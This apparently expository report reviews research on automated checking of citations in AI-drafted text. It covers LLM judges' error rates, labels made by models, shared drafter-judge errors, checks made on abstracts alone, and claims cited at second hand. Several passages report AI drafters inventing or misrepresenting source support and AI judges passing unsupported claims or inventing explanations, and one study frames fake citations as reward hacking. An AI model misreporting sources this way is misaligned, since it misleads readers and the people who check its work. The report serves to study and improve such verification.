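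The opposite mistake is to accept a page as support because it is on topic, and it does more harm. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 model configurations for this mistake using real legal citations. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the test substituted an unrelated case, but 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs when it kept the right case and changed only the page. The rates for changed pages may be slightly too low, since some of the substituted pages could support the claim by chance. Legal analysts agreed with the labels 84% to 88% of the time.

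A stricter prompt told the models to look for any quoted words and to judge that page alone. On court opinions, it raised GPT-4.1's detection rate for wrong pages from 38% to 66%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 11% to 23%. Opus 4.6's detection rate rose less, from 37% to 52%, but its false-positive rate rose only from 4% to 5%.

### Labels made by models

The PwC team scored the judges against an answer key that came mostly from other models. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave verdicts on all 1,248 questions. All six agreed on 870, and a human reviewer confirmed those verdicts. The reviewer individually decided the other 378, of which 263 concerned relevance and 115 concerned support.

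Two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, were also council members, and they came first on relevance and support respectively. On questions where the council was unanimous, including 509 of the 624 support questions, a council member matches the label automatically unless its answer changes when it is run again. The researchers argue that the overlap doesn't drive their results, because the disputed questions allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the council. GPT-5-mini did stay first on relevance there. On support, though, Opus's score fell from 0.75 to 0.67, while that of GPT-5.4-mini, which was not on the council, rose from 0.67 to 0.78 and took the lead. With only 115 disputed support questions, this is weak evidence for preferring GPT-5.4-mini but a good reason to distrust the original ranking.

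The human review may not have removed errors that all six models shared. A reviewer who knows that six models agree is likely to look less hard for a mistake, and the paper reports no second reviewer. Only 18% of the pairs count as supported, although the researchers left about 40% of the claims unedited, so more than half of the unedited claims must have failed. Either the generated report was poor or the labels are too strict. If the labels are too strict, the judges' false-positive rates are also wrong, and noisy labels can even reverse a ranking.

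### How well people agree

Human labels are better than automated verdicts, but people also disagree, mostly about how far a claim can go beyond its source and still count as supported. In *SimInter* (2026), when two annotators judged the same claim, one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported" 32% of the time.

Agreement is higher when the question is simpler or the evidence is easy to see. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 94 of 100 cited claims, but the LLM judge agreed with them on at most 69 because it was stricter. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a judge agreed with researchers 69% of the time on whether claims were fully supported, and it was more lenient than they were in 85% of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues found that when an exact quotation was supplied, two people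 agreed on 91% of 70 pairs, and the judge agreed with each of them about as often. A judge can be biased in either direction, and the size of the bias depends on the prompt and the kind of evidence.

This disagreement limits how high a verifier can score, and the limit can be estimated. If two equally careful annotators agree on 94% of pass-or-fail verdicts and make their mistakes independently, each is right about 97% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94), so a perfect verifier would score only about 97% against either one's labels. If they agree on 80%, the limit is about 89%. A verifier that scores above the limit is probably reproducing one annotator's habits. If the annotators share a misunderstanding, the real limit is lower than this estimate. Having two people settle their disagreements before scoring gives better labels than relying on either alone.

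### Errors that the drafter and the judge share

A judge can miss a drafter's mistake when both models hold the same false belief. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, had 13 models grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one that the models were still supposed to grade by. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge already believed, so the judges could follow the instruction when it didn't conflict with their memory.

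Most of the drop in scores came from judges rejecting answers that matched the altered reference. In a citation check, a judge could similarly reject an accurate claim because the paper's result is surprising. It may also make the opposite error and pass a figure of 23% that both it and the drafter learned in training, even though the paper reports 13%. Common changes to the prompt did not fix the problem. Reasoning models seem less prone to it, since one Qwen model lost 49 points on the science questions and its reasoning version lost 14.

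An automated judge can also fill a gap in the source from memory, as GPT-5 did in the legal test. It accepted some wrong-page citations that included a direct quotation, and in 92% of those cases a text search would have shown that the quoted words were not on the page.

A drafting model can reword a source smoothly but slightly change its meaning, and an automated judge may miss the change. The evidence on this is less direct. The eight PwC judges rejected nearly all claims that stated the opposite of the truth, but only about 86% of those that understated something, credited the wrong person or mixed true and false details. These errors were planted in a known text, so the judges may miss more of the distortions that arise naturally in drafting.

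### Checking with the same model or another one

Some evidence suggests that using a different model for the check helps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on maths, logic and knowledge questions. They calculated how much accuracy would improve if one model kept answering until another accepted the answer. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own work and largest when the checker came from a different model family. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. But none of the tasks involved comparing a claim with a source, where the checker is given the evidence and needs less knowledge of its own.

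Using a judge from a different company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate, whoever developed them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. Both results are plausible, because they come from different tasks and companies train their models on much of the same text. In *L-MARS* (2025), which describes a system that answers legal questions, two judges from different model families agreed well on citation support (kappa 0.68), but a blinded human check fell below the standard the researchers had set in advance.

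Some apparent self-favouring has other causes. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 was also worst at finding errors in Gemini's answers, so those errors may have been harder to spot. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models score selections of story constraints, which carry no trace of a model's writing style. The judges did not favour their own selections when authorship was hidden. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, regardless of its actual source.

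It makes sense for an AI drafter to have another company's model judge whether the sources support the text, without revealing who wrote it. Even if two models agree, their verdicts shouldn't count as independent. A text search or a human reader is likely to catch more errors than a third model.

### Testing a verifier before relying on it

Published error rates don't transfer well to a new draft. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on the same AI-written answers. The verifiers flagged from about 3% to about 18% of citations as unsupported. In a comparison of three of the verifiers on 300 cited sentences, 60% to 80% of the citations that one flagged as unsupported were supported according to another.

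Anyone who plans to rely on a verifier should therefore test it on their own material:

1. Collect about 100 sound pairs from the draft's field, preferably written by the same drafting model. Two people should read the sources and agree on the labels without seeing the verifier's verdicts.
2. Make 100 false pairs by changing one thing in each, such as a number, a population, a hedge or the direction of an effect. Include many hard cases, where the source stays the same but the passage comes from another part of it. A person should check every edit, because models asked to plant errors in the legal test often changed unrelated text.
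3. Run the verifier with the same prompt and the same text extraction as in real use.
4. Count the false pairs it passes and the sound pairs it fails separately. Decide in advance how to count "partially supported".
5. Repeat the test after every change of model or prompt, and from time to time even without one. In Kim and colleagues' test of reference checkers, the false-positive rate of a model with an unchanged name doubled in four months.

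*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also recommends publishing both error rates, their margins of error, and the size of the test set. It warns against assuming that error rates measured on one model's output apply to another's.

Suppose the verifier passes 12 of the 100 planted false pairs. The observed miss rate is 12%, but another 100 pairs would give a somewhat different result. A common adjustment for small samples adds two to the misses and two to the catches, which gives 14 ÷ 104, or 13.5%. The 95% confidence interval is then

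0.135 ± 1.96 × √(0.135 × 0.865 ÷ 104)

or about 7% to 20%. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because a verifier that misses 3% of faults has about a 5% chance of missing none in 100. If the verifier also fails 15 of the 100 sound pairs, the same calculation gives an interval of 9% to 23% for its false-positive rate.

In a draft with 64 sound pairs and 16 unsupported ones, this verifier would pass about two of the unsupported pairs (one to three, given the interval) and flag about ten of the sound ones, so about three in five of its flags would be right.

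The same error rates can correct a verifier's overall score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

true support rate = (pass rate + detection rate − 1) ÷ (detection rate + share of sound pairs passed − 1)

If the verifier passes 70% of the pairs in a draft, the estimate is (0.70 + 0.88 − 1) ÷ (0.88 + 0.85 − 1), or 79%. With 80 pairs in the draft and 200 in the test, their method gives an interval of 63% to 95%. That is precise enough to recognise a very bad draft but not to compare two decent ones.

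After an update to the verifier, comparing the old and new versions pair by pair is more informative than comparing their totals. If the old version misses 12 on one set of 100 pairs and the new version misses 20 on a different set, chance could explain the difference. But suppose both versions check the same 100 pairs, and the new one misses ten that the old one caught and catches two that the old one missed. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the verifier has probably got worse.

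### What can pass without a human reader

One argument for accepting clear passes automatically is that human checking also misses errors. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) was written by someone who had read the cited papers and was under no deadline, yet a check that required an exact quotation for each claim failed 5 of the 15 claims in the first draft. One contradicted its source and four were too broad. Accepting clear passes automatically also lets readers spend their time on the doubtful pairs.

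Goo and colleagues offer a way to decide which pairs are clear. Their verifier gives each pair a score, and a low score means support is unlikely. To set a threshold, the checker runs the verifier on pairs that people have labelled unsupported and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With 100 such pairs and a target of catching 90% of unsupported pairs, the threshold is the 91st score (101 × 0.9, rounded up). Every pair in the draft that scores at or below the threshold goes to a person, and the rest pass. In their test on two research agents' answers, this sent about 3% to 6% of the citations to a person.

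The guarantee holds only if the unsupported pairs used to set the threshold resemble those in the draft. Goo and colleagues set a threshold with easy cases, where the passage came from an unrelated part of the paper. It caught the intended 90% of similar cases, but only 37% of harder cases from another dataset. Setting the threshold with hard cases restores the guarantee, but a person then has to read more pairs.

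Goo and colleagues also found that verifiers agree well on which citations are supported, with scores of 0.90 to 0.96. These scores are weaker evidence for passing citations automatically than they seem, because two verifiers that each passed 90% of citations at random would score 0.90 on the same measure.

The case for human reading is strongest for the pairs of claim and source that a conclusion depends on. Suppose a conclusion depends on five citations and the drafting model gets 20% of its citations wrong. If the verifier misses 12% of faults, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of the five is unsupported but passes the check. If it misses half of them, as many models did with the wrong legal pages, the chance is 41%. Reading the five passages would reduce that risk and take little time.

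A person checking a claim should read the source before the automated judge's explanation, which may be invented. The remaining claim-source pairs can reasonably pass without human review if a text search has found the evidence passage in the source and the judge's score is above a threshold set with hard cases.

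## Sources behind paywalls and checks made on abstracts alone

Even a well-tested verifier can compare a claim only with the text it receives, and checkers often can't get the whole paper. They may have one of four things to read:

- the full text of the published version;
- a preprint;
- the abstract alone;
- nothing beyond the bibliographic record.

### How much a checker can open

The share of cited papers that a tool can open varies widely by field and age. Among the 992 references that Mocan and colleagues looked up, their tool obtained the full text for 86% in both computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. It obtained 90% of the papers from 2020 to 2022 but only 45% of those from before 2015.

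These rates also depend on which sources the tool searches. Adding two archives, Europe PMC and CORE, raised the biomedical figure from 21% to 35%. Of the 421 references the tool failed to obtain, 231 had no free copy on the web, 113 had a free copy that the tool missed, and 77 had no identifier. So at least 69% of the references were free to read, compared with the 57.6% that the tool obtained.

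Abstracts are much easier to find than full texts, though not in every database. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) looked up 4,000 biomedical papers and found abstracts for 98% to 99% of them in PubMed, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Crossref had abstracts for 75%, and none for papers from Elsevier or the American Chemical Society.

*Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) found no English abstract for 45.5% of all works in OpenAlex in May 2024. That count includes works in other languages and items such as tables of contents and advertisements, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary English-language papers lack abstracts. If one database has no abstract for a paper, the checker should try another before recording that there is none.

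### Pages that open without the paper

When a program requests a page, the server's reply includes a status code, and 200 means success. A publisher's site can send that code with a login form, a cookie notice or a free first page. A test that checks only the code will pass all three, and the support check that follows may then fail a sound citation. Some reviewers who tried Mocan and colleagues' tool saw this happen when it read only the free first pages of a paywalled paper and returned "not supported" instead of warning that it couldn't read the rest.

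Requiring a minimum length catches some of these pages. *DeepSciVerify* rejects any download that has fewer than 1,500 characters of text or opens like a correction or retraction notice. But 1,500 characters is about 250 words, so a login page that also shows the abstract could pass. It is safer to look for a methods section and a reference list, and to compare the download's page count with the page range in the bibliographic record.

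The checker can also retrieve the wrong paper's abstract. After a title search, *DeepSciVerify* accepts an abstract if at least 30% of the significant words in the cited title also appear in the title it found. If the draft cites "Medication errors by nurses on night shifts", the program would accept the abstract of a different paper called "Sleep of nurses on night shifts", which shares three of the five significant words, or 60%. A stricter match has little downside here, because the existence check has already found the right record.

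### What an abstract can settle

In an invented example, the abstract of Okafor and Lind's trial of a handover checklist reads: "In a randomised trial on 24 wards, a written checklist cut missed test results by 30% and shortened patients' stays." The full paper adds that stays were 0.8 days shorter for patients over 75, with no clear difference for younger ones, and that the trial left out night shifts.

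| Claim in the draft | Verdict on the abstract | Verdict on the full text |
|---|---|---|
| The checklist cut missed test results by 30% | Supported | Supported |
| The checklist did not reduce missed test results | Not supported | Not supported |
| The checklist shortened patients' stays | Supported | Partially supported |
| Stays were 0.8 days shorter for patients over 75 | Not checkable | Supported |
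| The trial included night shifts | Not checkable | Not supported |

A checker can settle the first two claims from the abstract because they concern the main result. The last two require the full paper, since abstracts seldom have room for subgroups, exact secondary figures, methods or limitations. The third claim is the most dangerous because the abstract appears to confirm it, leaving a checker no obvious reason to read further.

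Abstracts leave out much of what papers contain, so a claim's absence from an abstract doesn't show that the paper fails to support it. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, searched for "Spanish plume", the name of a European weather pattern. Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which covers full texts, returned 183. Some of that gap may arise because the two services index different works, but a checker who rejected every paper whose abstract didn't mention the subject would still wrongly reject many that discuss it.

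*Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tested this effect using claims about Dictyostelium, a slime mould studied by biologists. For claims whose evidence was missing from the cited abstract, adding passages from full papers made the cited paper easier to find for 46.6% of the claims and harder for 8.0%. In one case, the abstract described the organism's development in general terms and omitted the experiment behind the claim. The cited paper ranked 54th when the search covered only abstracts and first when it included the full text. The study tested searching for papers rather than judging claims, but a judge that has only the abstract lacks the same evidence.

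An abstract that contradicts a claim is much more useful for checking a citation than one that doesn't address it. *MagTrace* (2026), a study of AI answers about the magnetic properties of materials, had a judge compare each claim with the abstract of the paper cited for it. When the model answered from memory, the abstract contradicted the claim for 21 of the 122 citations with an abstract (17%). For the two systems with search, the rate was 5% to 7%. The study counts "contradicts", "does not address" and "no abstract" separately, as any abstract check should. With search, more abstracts failed to address the claim than contradicted it, so merging those two categories would have made the citations look much worse than the evidence allows.

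### Abstract first, full text if needed

In *DeepSciVerify* (May 2026), a first model compares the claim with the abstract and returns "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough information". The first two verdicts are final. If the verdict is "not enough information", the program looks for the full paper, picks the two passages closest in meaning to the claim, and gives them to a second model along with the abstract.

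The choice of the first model matters because models differ in how they handle abstracts that don't settle a claim. In a trial on 565 claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "supports" for 34% of those that the abstract couldn't settle. GPT-5.4 made the opposite error, answering "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support. This would be a fault in a model used alone, but in a two-stage system it only leads to some unnecessary reading. The researchers therefore used GPT-5.4 for the abstracts and the older GPT-4, which had the most balanced error rates, for the passages.

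They tested the system on 91 sentences from scientific papers, each paired with an abstract.

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Settled on the abstract, correctly | 57 |
| Settled on the abstract, wrongly | 4 |
| Sent to the full text, then supported or contradicted correctly | 13 |
| Sent to the full text, correctly left at "not enough information" | 9 |
| Sent to the full text, wrongly left at "not enough information" | 1 |
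| Sent to the full text, then supported or contradicted wrongly | 7 |

The system scored 86.7%, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4 working from abstracts alone. The difference is about four claims and could easily be chance. Much of any gain probably comes from pairing the two models, because using a single model for both stages changed its score by −1 to +5 points.

Reading the full text seems to have turned very few correct verdicts into wrong ones. The researchers count the seven wrong verdicts in the last row as new errors, but their scores suggest that most of these claims already had the wrong verdict. GPT-5.4 got about 67 claims right on abstracts alone. If 57 of those were the firm verdicts in the first row, its answer of "not enough information" was right for only about ten claims, and nine of those kept that verdict after it read the full text.

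The greater weakness of this order is that the system never checks the full paper once a claim passes on the abstract. It would pass the claim that the checklist shortened patients' stays, even though the full paper limits this finding to patients over 75. The test can't show how often this happens, because its labels also come from the abstracts. If an abstract overstates its paper, a verdict that repeats the overstatement counts as correct. The four errors in 61 early verdicts therefore measure how well the model read the abstracts, and a check against full papers could find more. The test claims may also have been easier than real ones, since GPT-3.5 produced the contradicted ones by negating sentences.

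A safer rule would be to try to get the full text whenever the claim includes a figure that isn't in the abstract, names a method, generalises about who benefits or states a cause, even if the abstract seems to agree.

Time is a weak reason to stop at the abstract. *DeepSciVerify* took an average of 4.2 seconds to fetch an abstract and 12.5 seconds to fetch a full text, though half of the full texts took under two seconds and a few took more than a minute. At 12.5 seconds each, trying to fetch the full texts of 40 references takes about eight minutes. Reading them is also cheap, at about one US cent per citation in He and colleagues' system.

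### Does the full text improve the result?

The best evidence for relying on abstracts comes from a different task. In *Affinage*, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026) used language models to describe what 19,293 human genes do, working from abstracts. They then repeated the work with full papers for a test set of 100 genes, but could obtain only about 46% of the cited papers. For the 76 genes that both versions described in substance, the full texts yielded 1,075 findings, 16.2% more than the 925 from the abstracts. With full papers, the reading stage used about 15 times as many tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge for model use.

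The extra findings didn't clearly improve the descriptions. A judge from another model family preferred the full-text version 20 times and the abstract version 24 times, with 33 ties. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman conclude that abstracts are the right default for describing genes on this scale, which seems reasonable. But the 44 comparisons that weren't ties are too few to rule out a moderate preference either way, and the full-text version was missing more than half of the full texts.

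The result also doesn't carry over well to checking citations. A summary of what a gene does needs main findings, which abstracts are written to present, and one missing detail hardly affects its quality, but a citation check may depend on that detail. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman argue that working from abstracts makes a system miss findings but doesn't make it less accurate, because their evaluation flags any claim that goes beyond the abstracts. Like the *DeepSciVerify* test, that evaluation would pass a claim that faithfully repeats an overstated abstract.

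Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PaperAsk*, tested claims against papers, and their result favours full texts. They gave three models the web addresses of three papers at a time, with one claim about each, and asked whether each paper supported its claim. A query failed if any of the three verdicts was wrong.

| Model | Failed queries, web interface | Failed queries, full text supplied |
|---|---|---|
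| GPT-4o | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 3% |

If errors are independent, these rates mean that 4% to 6% of individual verdicts were wrong through the web interfaces and at most 1% were wrong with the full text. Wu and colleagues found that the models read the abstract first and often stopped there, so they missed points later in the paper.

Paywalls don't explain this gap, and Wu and colleagues leave paywalled papers to future work. The comparison also changed more than the amount of text, because the web interfaces searched well beyond the addresses they were given, often bringing in several times as many sources, which may have confused the models. The test is still a warning that a model can have access to a whole paper and judge it by the abstract. In another test, on papers with free PDFs, models asked for the last sentence of the introduction often returned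 text from the abstract instead.

The models Wu and colleagues used are now old, but two of their precautions take little effort. One is to supply the text directly instead of a link. The other is to check one paper at a time, because the share of failed queries rose to between 54% and 72% when a query contained ten papers. A query with more papers has more chances to fail, but the implied error rate per verdict also rose, to between 7% and 12%.

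Al Kalbani and colleagues measured how access affects AI tools' ability to find papers, though not their ability to check claims. They took a published review of the Spanish plume, based on 102 articles, and asked AI tools to find articles containing that phrase. Two coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its browser, searched once without a library login and once with one. OpenAI's Codex found 42 of the 102 articles without the login and 82 with it, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 15 and 79. Each agent ran only once in each condition, but gains of 40 and 64 articles are too large to plausibly be chance.

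Subscriptions were only one of the barriers. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its site blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and the agent found none of the 11 in the set. Codex, which wasn't blocked, found eight. Many older articles in the journal *Weather* were online only as scanned images, so a text search couldn't match the phrase. The login also got the agents past some sites' blocks on automated visitors, so it's unclear from the test how much of the gain came from the subscriptions themselves. For someone checking citations, it matters more that most of the articles the agents had missed existed and were available to a researcher.

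### A ledger of 40 citations

A report on a draft's citations has to show how much of each source the checker saw. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a study of academic ebook collections, does this for its own literature review. It records whether each source was seen as full text, as an abstract and metadata only, or only as a mention in another source, and it limits each claim to what that level of access can support.

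The ledger below does the same for an invented draft with 40 claim-citation pairs.

| What the checker read | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported | Not checkable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published full text | 16 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Full text of a preprint | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Abstract only | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Bibliographic record only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 40 |

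One abstract contradicted the claim it was cited for, so that claim counts as not supported. Four other abstracts didn't address their claims. Those claims go under "not checkable", along with the claims that cite the six papers for which the checker found no text.

Without the rows, a drafter could report from the same results that 88% of the citations showed no fault (35 of 40), that 83% of those with a verdict were supported (25 of 30), that 63% of all citations were supported (25 of 40), or that only 45% were supported when checked against the full text (18 of 40). All four figures are correct, but the first counts the ten citations that nobody could check as if they had passed.

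Of the 22 pairs with a full text, 18 passed (82%), but that rate isn't a safe estimate for the rest. The unread papers are likely to be older and to come from different fields, and the drafting model may have guessed more about them because it couldn't read them either. If the 30 existing verdicts are right, the ledger shows only that between 25 and 35 of the 40 citations are supported. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because it includes seven passes based on abstracts, which the full texts could still qualify.

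A "not checkable" label also needs a reason next to it, because a blocked page is worth trying again by a different route, while ambiguous text needs a person to interpret it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a judge rechecked 6,852 citations and marked 2.74% (about 188) "unverifiable". In 23.9% of these cases, the judge's explanation mentioned refused access, such as a blocked request or a cookie wall. The true share could be higher, because the count came from a keyword search, which would miss cases where the judge met a barrier but didn't mention it.

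### Getting hold of the text

The cheapest remedy is a better search for free copies that need no login. It could have recovered up to 113 of the 421 papers that Mocan and colleagues' tool failed to obtain.

For the rest, the author can often supply a PDF. This avoids the paywall and any block on automated visitors, and the checker can record exactly which file it used. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the PDFs of all 102 articles and asked for a supporting quotation from each. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched the article word for word. Google's NotebookLM changed the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations, and more than half of its exact ones weren't on the page it named. Of the articles that mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing, the tools described between 40% and 79% as discussing it in substance, even though they had the full text.

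With a library login, the author doesn't have to collect files one by one. Codex and Claude Code found most of the 102 articles this way, but missed 20 and 23 respectively. Claude Code found only 39% of the articles from before 2000, compared with 93% of those from 2020 onward. Scanned pages need text recognition before a program can search them. A university's subscription also doesn't automatically allow its users to pass articles to an AI company, so the licence is worth checking first. Mocan and colleagues think publishers or groups of institutions are better placed than individual researchers to negotiate such rights.

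Preprints are free and often close to the published paper, but reviewers may have made the authors change a number, drop an analysis or soften a conclusion, so preprints have their own row in the ledger. Comparing the preprint's abstract with the published one is a quick test. If the main figures differ, the preprint can't confirm any exact number in the draft. If they match, the preprint is good evidence for the main result, but secondary figures may still have changed.

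Some companies license articles from publishers and let AI tools search them. One of these, Scite, can connect to ChatGPT and Claude. According to Mi's *Features and Limitations of Scite Assistant and Scite MCP*, a University of Hong Kong library guide, Scite covers 306.3 million works but has full texts for only 41.2 million, about 13%. A paper's presence in such an index therefore doesn't show that the tool has read more than its abstract.

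Scite's assistant also has a "fact checks" list, which marks sources as verified if it rates them as relevant. In one of Mi's tests, the assistant cited a study of physical performance tests for people with a rare joint disorder as a general account of open access in libraries. A licensed index can supply text that a checker couldn't otherwise get, but its output needs the same check for source support as any other draft.

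The most ambitious remedy is for journals to require authors to submit the full text of every source they cite, as Glynn (2025) proposes in *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations*. Only editors and reviewers would see the files, and for a book the relevant chapter would be enough. Glynn argues that this would add little work because responsible researchers don't cite papers based on their abstracts alone, so they should already have the full texts.

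The proposal borrows from a 2023 New York court case in which two lawyers cited judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court told them to produce copies, they could supply only excerpts, which ChatGPT had also invented. Showing that a source doesn't exist can take hours of searching, but producing a copy of a real one is usually easy.

Copyright is the main obstacle Glynn considers to depositing texts with a journal. An American court ruled in 2013 that a law firm could copy scientific articles as evidence for patent applications, and Glynn thinks the same reasoning might protect these deposits. Other countries have narrower exceptions, so authors would sometimes have to explain why they couldn't submit a text. Editors would investigate only those cases.

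Glynn claims that deposits of cited papers would effectively immunise journals against fabricated references. This is plausible for references that an author never looked up, since the author would have no file to send. But someone would have to open the files, and Glynn acknowledges that a determined cheat could fabricate an article. A deposited paper can also fail to support the claim it is cited for, but reviewers could check this in the deposited copy, even if their own libraries don't have the paper.

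Evidence-first drafting follows much the same rule without a journal requiring it. In the invented ledger, the saved files would include full texts for 22 of the 40 pairs, and the drafter would know from the start which 18 still needed one.

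## Claims cited at second hand

A drafter can learn what a paper supposedly showed without opening it, because other papers describe it. Suppose a nursing guide by Osei says a paper by Tanaka showed that chair exercises reduce falls (both sources are invented). The drafter reads Osei, writes the claim into the draft and cites Tanaka. Tanaka's paper exists, the reference is correct, and the paper is about exercise and falls, so the citation passes an existence check and a quick look at the topic. But nobody has compared the claim with Tanaka's text, so its accuracy in the draft depends on Osei's account.

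Someone who has read only Osei can cite the claim in three ways:

| Citation in the draft | What a reader will find | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tanaka, as if the drafter had read it | Whatever Tanaka actually wrote | Nobody has compared the claim with the source |
| Osei, as if Osei had made the finding | The claim, but no data | Supported at second hand only |
| Osei, openly, for an account of Tanaka | The account, as described | None in the citation, though Osei may be wrong about Tanaka |

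The open version is honest because it is a statement about Osei's guide, and anyone can check it there. It is also the right form when the drafter can't get the original. An AI drafting tool can easily produce the hidden version, because the pages it retrieves are full of other papers' references, which it can copy.

Each retelling of a claim can introduce an error. Baethge and Jergas estimated that about 17% of quotations in medical papers are wrong. If each retelling independently had that error rate, the chance of at least one error would be 31% after two retellings and 43% after three. The real chance could be higher, because people may prefer to repeat the more striking version of a claim.

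### How claims change on the way

The best-known example is a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. It covered 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received opioids, as Becker notes in a *BMJ* editorial. *Opioid Consumption After Upper Extremity Surgery* gives the result as 4 cases of addiction among 11,882 patients. The letter concluded that "the development of addiction is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction", according to Consumerist's *These 101 Words May Have Pushed Opioids Into Dangerous Popularity* (2017). The same sentence refers to opioid use in hospitals, so it is not evidence about people who take opioids at home for years.

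In 2017, Pamela Leung and colleagues examined how 608 later publications had cited the letter. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72% cited it as evidence that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction, and 81% left out that the patients were in hospital. Inverse reported the first count as 439, and The Washington Times (2017) reported the second as 491. These counts imply that at least 322 publications, more than half, did both.

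Leung and colleagues believe this pattern contributed to the opioid crisis by easing prescribers' worries about addiction, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. A citation count can't establish that. It also can't show how many of the citing authors had read the letter, since someone could read all five sentences and still not mention that the patients were in hospital. Some omissions may have been deliberate. Citations more than doubled in 1996, when the opioid OxyContin went on sale, and manufacturers used the letter to persuade doctors.

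News reports about the letter introduced further errors. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter*, nearly 40,000 patients had received the drugs. That figure includes patients in the group who did not receive them, and using it lowers the addiction rate from 0.03% to 0.01%. Inverse summarised the letter as a statement about chronic pain, repeating the misreading that had caused the harm. Both articles were about that harm, so writers can misreport a source even when they are critical of it.

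A single letter can show how a claim loses its limits, but not how a whole field comes to believe something. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied this with a network of 242 papers and the 675 citations between them. All the papers addressed the belief that the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce a protein called beta amyloid, which then injures them. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* quotes the three distortions that Greenberg found:

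- Citation bias: authors passed over papers that refuted or weakened the belief.
- Amplification: papers with no data on the question spread the belief further.
- Invention: authors turned a hypothesis into a fact simply by citing it as one.

Because of amplification, a checker can't treat the number of papers that repeat a claim as evidence for it. Even papers with data may not be independent. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009) reports that the most authoritative papers in Greenberg's network included four from one laboratory, two of which used the same data without citing each other. The post also wrongly describes the patients as having Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg's abstract mentions Alzheimer's only to explain that the protein also builds up in the brain in that disease. A drafter who relied on the post but cited Greenberg would be citing a real paper for the wrong disease.

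Other researchers have found similar chains in other fields. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced an estimate of how much of the world lichens cover to a 1987 publication that offered no evidence and was not peer reviewed. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, sometimes with a different number or context. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 follow-up studies of a type of lung surgery, in which an article questioning the surgery received only two citations. Researchers choose cases like these because they already suspect a problem, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

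Corrections can spread in the same way. Many scholars have written that spinach got its reputation for iron from German chemists who misplaced a decimal point in the 1930s. Rekdal (2014) investigated this story in *Academic urban legends*, and Inside Higher Ed reports that there is no evidence for either the chemists or their error. The story had spread through careless citations by people who were complaining about careless research. A correction therefore needs the same check as the claim it disputes. A real correction may also be hard to find. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that authors keep favouring an entrenched claim in their citations after others have criticised it.

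### How many people read what they cite

Copying a reference from another paper saves time and is hard or impossible to expose, as the University of Bergen notes in its announcement of a lecture by Rekdal. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated indirectly how common it is by looking for misprints in about 4,300 citations of a well-known physics paper. They found 196 citations with a wrong volume, page or year, but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. Many people are unlikely to make the same typing error independently, so most of those 78 citations were probably copied.

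Their simplest estimate assumes that people who read the paper type the reference from the original and occasionally make a new mistake. Everyone else copies a reference from an earlier paper, along with any misprint in it. On these assumptions, the share of citers who read the paper is roughly

different misprints ÷ all misprints = 45 ÷ 196 = 23%

A fuller model gave about 20%.

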